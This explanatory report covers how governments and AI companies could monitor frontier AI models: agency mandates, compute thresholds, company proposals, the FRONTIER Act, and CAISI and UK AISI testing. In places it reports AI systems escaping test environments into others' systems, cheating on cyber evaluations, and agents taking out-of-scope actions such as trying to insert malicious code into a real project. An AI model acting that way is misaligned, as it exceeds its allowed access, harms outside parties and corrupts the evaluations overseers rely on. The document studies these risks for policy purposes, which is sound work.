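# Designing agencies to monitor frontier AI: how governments and AI companies could share the work, and who checks the checkers

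## Frontier AI and the public bodies that watch it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such models can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called frontier developers. Since 2023, governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have set up offices to find out what these models can do and how safely the companies build them. None of those offices trains frontier models, which causes much of the difficulty in designing a monitoring agency.

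Because the frontier moves, lawmakers who need a fixed definition have based it on the computing power used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same computing and revenue thresholds.

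The advantage of computing power as a measure is that a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. But it gauges danger only crudely. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

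### Why a government would want its own view

Most official attention goes to national security. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help to defend a network or to break into it. A model with expert knowledge of biology or chemistry might help someone build a weapon they could not have built alone. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include those in which a model provides expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

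California's list also includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. People in the field call this loss of control, and by autumn 2026 it had some small precedents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counted four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from the company's test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar testing incidents. In each case the company reported on itself, and outsiders have no easy way to tell whether there were others.

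Developers also use their AI models in their own research, and if each generation speeds up the making of the next, abilities could grow faster than anyone outside the company can follow. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of five companies' policy statements, reports that Anthropic has suggested slowing it with a treaty like SALT, the Cold War arms-limitation talks. If the worry is sound, governments need to look at models during internal deployment, when they are in use inside the company but no customer has seen them. SB 53 partly covers this period by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

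### The basic problem

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts frontier AI with car safety. The US road-safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards. It can do this because anyone can buy a car. Before release, however, a frontier model exists only on computers that its developer controls. The developer also employs the people who understand the model best and holds the records of what went wrong in testing.

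The American testing centre, CAISI, has assessed Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to NIST, the federal standards institute that houses it. These models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained system for anyone to download. But CAISI needs an American company's consent to test its unreleased models.

An agency can deal with this by depending on the companies or by building a rival capacity of its own. Meta's proposal leans heavily on the companies, which, as Pielemeier and colleagues describe it, would give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. OpenAI would rather see the government build CAISI into its central testing body. Depending on the companies is quick and cheap, but the agency sees what a company chooses to show it, as presented by the company's own staff. Building independent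 capacity takes money and scarce staff, and the US government currently funds little of it. ABC News put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

California's legislators made reporting mandatory because they found that developers' voluntary reports were not all "consistent and sufficient". Such a law can make a company hand over documents, but the state still needs people who can tell whether the documents are correct.

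### The bodies that exist in December 2026

CAISI has had three names. According to *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki page from the EA Crux Project, the US government announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and MeriTalk noted that the new name dropped the word "safety". Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The older abbreviation, CAISI, is easier to distinguish from the names of similar bodies.

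NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. The same small office must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it both tests the companies and defends their interests abroad.

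The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the British government's testing body. It has run joint tests with CAISI both before and after the two bodies were renamed.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the information about a model that California's SB 53 makes developers post on their websites goes directly to regulators under the European act.

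Three American states have frontier AI laws. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, will administer the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at the developers' expense. The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, has created a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

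The White House has its own task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which deals with AI companies on their voluntary promises. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it.

### A short chronology

- July 2023: Leading AI companies give President Joe Biden's White House voluntary commitments on safe development.
- October 2023: Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
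- November 2023: The US government announces its AI Safety Institute, at a summit in Britain.
- August 2024: The institute signs agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- January 2025: Trump, back in office, revokes several of Biden's AI directives.
- June 2025: The institute becomes CAISI.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026.
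- March 2026: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the final version of the RAISE Act.
- May 2026: CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2026: Trump signs an executive order on AI innovation and security.
- July 2026: The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have now each published a plan for regulation, as Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported.
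- August 2026: The White House goes over a voluntary scheme with four companies for government testing up to 30 days before release, by the account of Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*.
- September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- November 2026: New York opens registration for large frontier developers, who must register by 1 January 2027.
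- December 2026: The White House announces dates for the accord's promises, the first of them 31 December.

### Four ways to share the work

Designs for a monitoring agency differ mainly in who carries out the technical inspections and who can require them. Most designs fit one of four arrangements.

When a government tests models by agreement, public officials are in charge of the tests, but their access depends on the company's goodwill. CAISI works this way. Its agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

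In co-regulation, companies help write detailed rules and a public authority approves or enforces them. An existing example is the European code of practice, which independent experts drafted with developers taking part. It explains how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act.

A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members. A government agency oversees it and can reject or change those rules. One such body, FINRA, has long overseen American stockbrokers. Frontier AI has no SRO yet, though Google has proposed a similar body, a Federal AI Regulation Organization.

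Private auditors and evaluators are outside organisations that a developer brings in to check its models or its conduct. Under the White House accord, for instance, each of the six signatories is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026.

California and New York both require each large developer to write and publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. Both states can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. This is close to co-regulation, but no public authority has to approve the framework beforehand, so the developer decides how strict it is.

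### Monitoring, evaluating, auditing and licensing

People often use these four terms interchangeably. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test how much each new model helps with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a certain level. An evaluator questions the model and reports how much help it gives. If this happens before the public can use the model, it is a pre-release evaluation. An auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results.

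An audit may find that a company kept every promise while an evaluation finds a dangerous ability in its model. This can happen if the company set its threshold too high. Under Google's plan, as Pielemeier and colleagues summarize it, established audit firms would at first check only whether a company had followed its own stated process. That is an audit in the narrow sense, and it would not show whether the process was any good.

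Monitoring is ongoing and draws on test results, audit reports, incident reports and information about how a company is using a model internally. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, while the limit under New York's *S. 8828* is 72 hours.

Official language doesn't clearly separate these jobs. Under the accord as signed, an independent "auditor or evaluator" was to assess whether a company's internal controls work. By December, the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A firm could reasonably read that as a request to check paperwork, test models or keep a continuous watch, which require different staff and access. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI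 labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the agreement also doesn't specify when the auditors must finish.

A licensing authority can refuse a developer permission to proceed until the developer satisfies it, which a body that only monitors, evaluates or audits cannot do. In 2023, Microsoft proposed that a new regulator license the most capable models before deployment, as well as the data centres used to train them. Anthropic wants an agency that can block a model's release if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

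In New York, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and the people to contact. Although this requirement somewhat resembles licensing, a developer can file the statement, pay its share of the oversight office's costs and go ahead without any official having judged the model safe.

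## Mandates: what a monitoring agency may see, demand and forbid

Under its registration rule, New York learns who is building frontier models. An agency needs stronger legal powers to find out whether a model is dangerous or to keep it off the market. An agency's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that lawmakers give it, and most of the 2026 argument over frontier AI is about how extensive that mandate should be.

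### Seven powers, from weakest to strongest

The most limited power is to receive reports. The company has to notice an event, decide that it meets the legal definition and describe it, so the agency learns only what the company already knows. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Larger developers would also summarise, every three months by default, the catastrophic risks of their internal use of models.

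If the agency can also demand documents, which the company must keep and hand over, it can compare a summary with the test logs behind it. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to keep unredacted assessments and the supporting material for at least five years and show them to federal officials on request. Officials still have to know what to ask for, and the files will contain nothing about an ability that nobody tested.

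Testing a model can reveal something the company has missed. It requires the company to give testers access to the model, often including a version with its safeguards switched off, so that they can tell whether the model lacks an ability or its filters are blocking it. If testers get dangerous help out of the model, they have shown that it has the ability. Failing to get that help is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because testers with more skill or time might have succeeded.

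An agency that can only read and test has no say in how much danger is acceptable. To have a say, it needs the power to set standards that companies must build into their safety frameworks. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes giving a federal regulator this power. The regulator would set minimum standards in five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control. Later revisions could change the technical details but could not lower the margin of safety.

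To verify compliance, an agency sends people into the company. They get access to its records, systems and staff so that the agency can learn whether the promised tests took place. ARI envisions teams like those the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest American banks. The examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Private firms might eventually help with the first check, but ARI would never delegate the second.

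Fines make it expensive for a company to ignore an agency's other demands, though they give the agency no new information. Their effect depends on the company's revenue. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. That is about a fifth of annual revenue for the smallest company in the bill's top tier, but less than 1% for a company with $50 billion in annual sales. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would instead scale penalties with global revenue and increase them for repeat violations.

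The strongest power is to block or withdraw a model by ordering the developer to keep it from customers, take it away from them, or stop its own staff using it. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls every copy. Once the developer has published the weights, an order to it cannot retrieve the copies other people hold.

Lawmakers can grant a strong power without the weaker ones that would help officials use it well. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model, but it gives the government no right to test one. The Secretary would depend largely on reports from companies and private verifiers. OpenAI has proposed nearly the reverse, in which government testers would see every leading model but could not halt any of them.

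### What the 2026 proposals would allow

Meta is furthest from accepting a power to block releases. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, the company rejects the premise of pre-release review and argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". Meta instead offers partly trained models and staff, which might let officials learn of a new ability before a model is finished. But a partly trained model isn't what customers will use, because later training can add abilities and safeguards, and Meta doesn't mention outside audits in its statement, which might fill the gap.

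Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes that a developer about to release a materially new frontier model sign an attestation that it has followed its own framework and applied appropriate standards. The attestation would go to an industry-funded body supervised by a government agency. The developer would have a chance to fix problems before the annual auditor finalised a report, and the report would stay confidential. Separately, developers would give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive national security fields. A signed attestation is useful to a regulator if a false one carries a penalty, but the paper doesn't name any penalties.

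OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings along with its response. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

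Khan (2026) marked up OpenAI's plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, under the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and pointed out that the testing requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to test. This seems right, and it creates an awkward incentive, because Congress could in effect exempt the companies without voting to do so, by leaving CAISI's budget at its present $10 million a year.

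Anthropic wants an agency that can act against a developer, but only after one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents. These are system cards (accounts of a model's abilities and test results), periodic risk reports and independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
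4. The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents these as options for lawmakers, along with several limits on the agency. The agency might have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one, with temporary measures available when a catastrophe is imminent. It would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standards. It could act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

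That last limit means that if the developer and a qualified evaluator both consider a model safe, the agency can't stop it, even if the agency's own scientists disagree. This makes the evaluator the gatekeeper, and the developer chooses the evaluator unless the government assigns one. The plan also doesn't require approval before each release. Khan likened Anthropic's proposals to aviation regulation, with a government able to block or reverse deployments that fail, but the framework's ban covers only "further" models. The agency could act against the model that caused the trouble only with a fine or the extreme-case remedy.

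The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, as his office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026).

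Such an order would start as a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then produce adequate evidence and decide within 30 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it on a fresh finding. A model could therefore stay switched off for about four and a half months before the Secretary needed a fresh finding to keep it off, although the order must end sooner if the danger ends. Breaking an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who does it wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

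An emergency halt under ARI would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension, and the halt would stay in force while the court reviewed the case on a fast schedule. ARI would also let officials recall a model from service. The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

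In September 2026, the FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before companies could market them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress had not enacted their bill as of February 2026, when the legislation tracker AGORA collected the text for *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

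The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the restriction's targets. An earlier draft limited the restriction to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the bill as introduced has no end date. Khan warned that OpenAI's plan could override state law before its federal replacement worked. The same could happen here, since the restriction would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks.

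### Who counts as a frontier developer

All these powers apply only to companies above some line, and the proposals draw it in different places.

| Law or proposal | Training operations | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, large developers | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Anthropic | More than 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
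| ARI | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Google | 10^26, as a placeholder | None |

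OpenAI gives no figure for the threshold and refers to "the most capable" models. Khan noted that whether OpenAI's plan protects start-ups or entrenches incumbents depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance.

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about two weeks of continuous training to reach Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 operations and nearly five months to reach the others' threshold of 10^26.

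A computing threshold misses dangerous models when developers learn to get more out of each operation. It also misses a small model trained on the outputs of a large one, which can gain some of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the computation. But it includes a model whose developer used a lot of computing power badly. Google considers the measure "both over- and under-broad" for these purposes.

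Most of the proposals allow for corrections to the threshold. ARI would have the regulator review it on a fixed schedule, and Anthropic suggests adding a capability test later. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency when setting them, but those advances are the main reason to expect that a smaller training run will one day produce a dangerous model. If that happened, Congress would have to change the law to cover such a model.

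Revenue and spending tests keep universities and small firms out, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. A well-funded laboratory with no product could spend $3 billion on training and still fall outside the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, because that tier also requires revenue. The laboratory would have to report critical incidents and obey emergency orders, but it would not have to give the government a framework or summaries of internal risk. Anthropic's test includes such a laboratory because a company can meet it through either revenue or spending. SB 53 has a different problem because it counts all of a company's revenue. A bank or retailer that trained one unremarkable model above the computing threshold would have the same duties as OpenAI.

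Google wants the 10^26 figure replaced promptly by a standard based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction. Such a standard would target the danger directly, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it, and a developer that wants to avoid the rules has little reason to test thoroughly. Google's standard might also miss a model that was mediocre at biology and hacking but could run AI research by itself, which Anthropic, OpenAI and ARI all treat as a serious risk. For now, the least bad arrangement seems to be a low computing threshold that triggers testing, with heavier duties for models that turn out to be capable.

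### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose an invented company, Northmere, finishes training a model called Heron in January, using 3 × 10^26 operations. Northmere is big enough to count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act. On 1 February its staff begin using Heron to write code and run experiments. In March, Heron fails a biological test because it gives people without laboratory training more help with a dangerous virus than Northmere's safety framework permits. The company adds a filter, and Heron passes the same test in May. Northmere plans to release Heron on 1 July. Nobody at the company knows that a skilled tester could get round the filter in an afternoon.

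Under OpenAI's plan, government testers needn't see Heron until Northmere prepares to release it. Outside assessors would look at powerful internal deployments from time to time and send their findings to CAISI, so officials might hear about the March result in the spring, depending on the assessors' schedule. A failed test that harmed nobody may not count as a reportable incident. In June, CAISI gets past the filter and recommends a better one. Northmere can release Heron anyway, so long as it publishes the finding and its response. If CAISI is still waiting for computers when the deadline passes, Northmere can release Heron without the test.

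Under Anthropic's rules, the outcome depends largely on when Northmere's next risk report is due. Developers would publish a report at least every six months, covering any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones they sell. If Northmere's next report is due in April, it has to discuss Heron's biological abilities, and an independent evaluator can examine the model and publish a disagreement. If the evaluator gets past the filter and finds a significant risk of catastrophe, that establishes the fourth violation, and the agency can take action against Northmere. But if the last report came out in January, the next is due in July, and Heron could reach customers before any evaluator has examined it. If the evaluator misses the hole in the filter, the agency could not act on a contrary result from its own laboratory alone, assuming lawmakers had adopted that limit.

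The FRONTIER Act would require closer monitoring during the months of internal use. Northmere would need a licensed private verifier with access to its systems and records on request. The verifier would have to judge whether Heron's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, the bill's test for adequate safety, and report at least every six months. The government would also get a quarterly summary of internal risks. If the verifier decided in March that Heron posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend even the internal use.

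Because only Northmere's staff would be using the model, the verifier would more likely recommend a stronger filter. Northmere would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on it. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although the Under Secretary could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. Without such rules, Heron would go on sale on 1 July unless the Secretary intervened. ARI, by contrast, defines internal use as a form of deployment, so its federal standards would apply to Heron from 1 February.

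### The argument for a power to block

The case for letting a government stop a model can be put as five premises:

1. A frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an epidemic, that nobody could reverse.
2. A developer might release such a model, through misjudgement or because its competitors are close behind.
3. Publicity, fines and lawsuits would not prevent every such release.
4. Officials could recognise enough of the dangerous models in time.
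5. The harm they prevented would outweigh the harm done by their mistakes, by delay and by misuse of the power.

The companies largely agree on the first two premises. OpenAI lists catastrophic risks similar to Anthropic's and expects faster AI development to increase competitive pressure. They disagree on the third. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient", while OpenAI relies on published findings, enforceable reporting duties and liability for severe harm. Liability is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and any damage beyond that amount costs it nothing extra. Khan also observed that OpenAI states the liability rule as a single principle and leaves the details to Congress.

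Critics of the fourth premise have a good deal of evidence. Khan found no agreed way to measure loss of control, self-improving AI, or even dangerous ability in cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of frontier models are dangerous enough to block, and that testers catch 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones. Out of 500 models, they would block nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 25 of the 490 safe ones, so nearly three in four blocks would be mistakes.

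On these numbers, those blocks are still worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.7 times as much damage as holding back a safe one. An epidemic would easily exceed that ratio. A $1 billion loss of property, which also counts as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act, might not, since a month without its newest model could cost a large developer a comparable sum. The argument therefore supports a temporary halt over the worst dangers better than it supports a general licence for every model, which would require officials to judge a much wider range of risks with tests that don't yet exist.

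Meta's main complaint is delay, and a slow agency could do damage. The proposals differ on who bears the consequences. Under OpenAI's plan, the model is released if the agency misses its deadline. ARI would halt further development or deployment until any dispute over a safeguard's adequacy is resolved. Much of the delay could be avoided by testing earlier. Heron was in use at Northmere for five months before its release date, and testers who started in February could have found the hole in the filter without delaying the release.

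Some people who otherwise want strong rules worry about political abuse, since an administration could hold up a company that had annoyed it or go easy on a friendly one. ARI claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, denying officials the legal power to block models hasn't stopped them from doing it, and has only meant that they do it without written reasons that a company could challenge in court.

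The FRONTIER Act tries to replace that pressure with a formal procedure. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days. But an official could avoid the procedure by citing some other ground. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending" one, so a government lawyer could argue that the risk need only exist today, even if no disaster is close. And until the Secretary issues a final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections, so a company might wait up to 45 days before it could raise any others. ARI's 72-hour limit would protect companies better from a vindictive official, as long as the government can assemble its evidence that fast.

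A foreign company can ignore an order from the US Secretary of Commerce and publish its model's weights for anyone to download. If an equally capable open model is already available, blocking an American one hurts its developer and achieves little else. If the foreign models are some months behind, a block gives defenders those months to repair software or prepare for an outbreak. The case for a block is stronger when an American developer is about to publish its own weights, because an order won't work after publication.

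Other measures have to deal with models beyond the agency's reach. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised evaluation, which would at least keep untested foreign models off government computers. Google hopes countries will agree to accept each other's verification of models. Anthropic devotes the second half of its framework to defences that work wherever a dangerous model comes from, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and watching for the first signs of a new disease.

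## Government testing by agreement with the companies

None of the federal proposals from 2026 is law, so American officials still need a developer's consent to test a model before its release. British officials do too.

### How a test by agreement works

CAISI made its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson described the revised agreements to Axios as "updated MOUs", or memorandums of understanding, which set out what each side intends to do and which a court would not normally enforce. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Besides testing, they cover joint research and work in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In late June, Meta was under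 pressure to join the reviews, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the testers access to a model. NIST says developers "frequently" supply CAISI with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Testers would also want the finished version of Heron, the invented model with the leaky filter, to find out how long it takes to get past the filter.

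CAISI can get help with testing. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government who can take part in evaluations and comment on them. Outside firms also contribute tests. In October 2026, the data company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

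The testers then tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to change. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements. Its announcement does not require companies to fix problems before release, or require CAISI to publish the problems it finds.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST announced the number without listing the models or the results. A few results are public. In late 2024 CAISI and its British counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, and in July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The results of CAISI's other tests of unreleased American models are harder to find.

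### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before and after deployment and passes its findings to companies and national security officials, according to the UK government. But it publishes much of its work, including test designs and scores. One example is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, about a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

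AISI first gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, in which it had to break into a target system and retrieve hidden data. For the two harder difficulty levels, AISI ran each model five times and let it use up to 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

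Such challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview got 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

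The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model was still improving as it approached the token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack industrial ones.

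In May 2026 AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. It took over The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts, up from three of 10 for the earlier checkpoint, and Cooling Tower in three of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, because three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Luck is a less likely explanation for the success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. If a company delivers an early checkpoint for testing and sells a later one, the government may have tested a weaker model than the one customers get.

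Scores can also mislead when a model cheats. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so somebody has to read how a model reached an answer before trusting the score.

The tests themselves can also do harm. Late that month, AI agents under test took actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents had internet access and that their cyber misuse filters were off. AISI deserves credit for publishing the incident and later describing the security changes it had made, but developers now have a concrete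 reason to ask how safely a government will handle a model with its safeguards off.

### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury and the national security agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and cyber defence, and a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their strongest models early. A model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify. CAISI's parent, NIST, has only a consulting role.

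Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Public release comes after the partners' access, at a time the order doesn't specify, although several news reports described the window as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a single day of government access would satisfy it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

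Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. But developers that take part have few procedural rights. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor noted that the government has no deadline for responding and developers have few ways to challenge a decision based on classified evidence.

Officials finished the framework by the deadline and went over it with companies on 4 August, but they did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all commented on a draft. The order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions*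 (Conner, 2026) calls the whole arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes largely from people briefed at the August meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework reportedly requires secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on which staff can use the models. Officials from several agencies take part in each review. They asked companies for models as close to release as possible, which would reduce the checkpoint problem. It was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, which is a problem for the British institute because its work depends on early access to American models.

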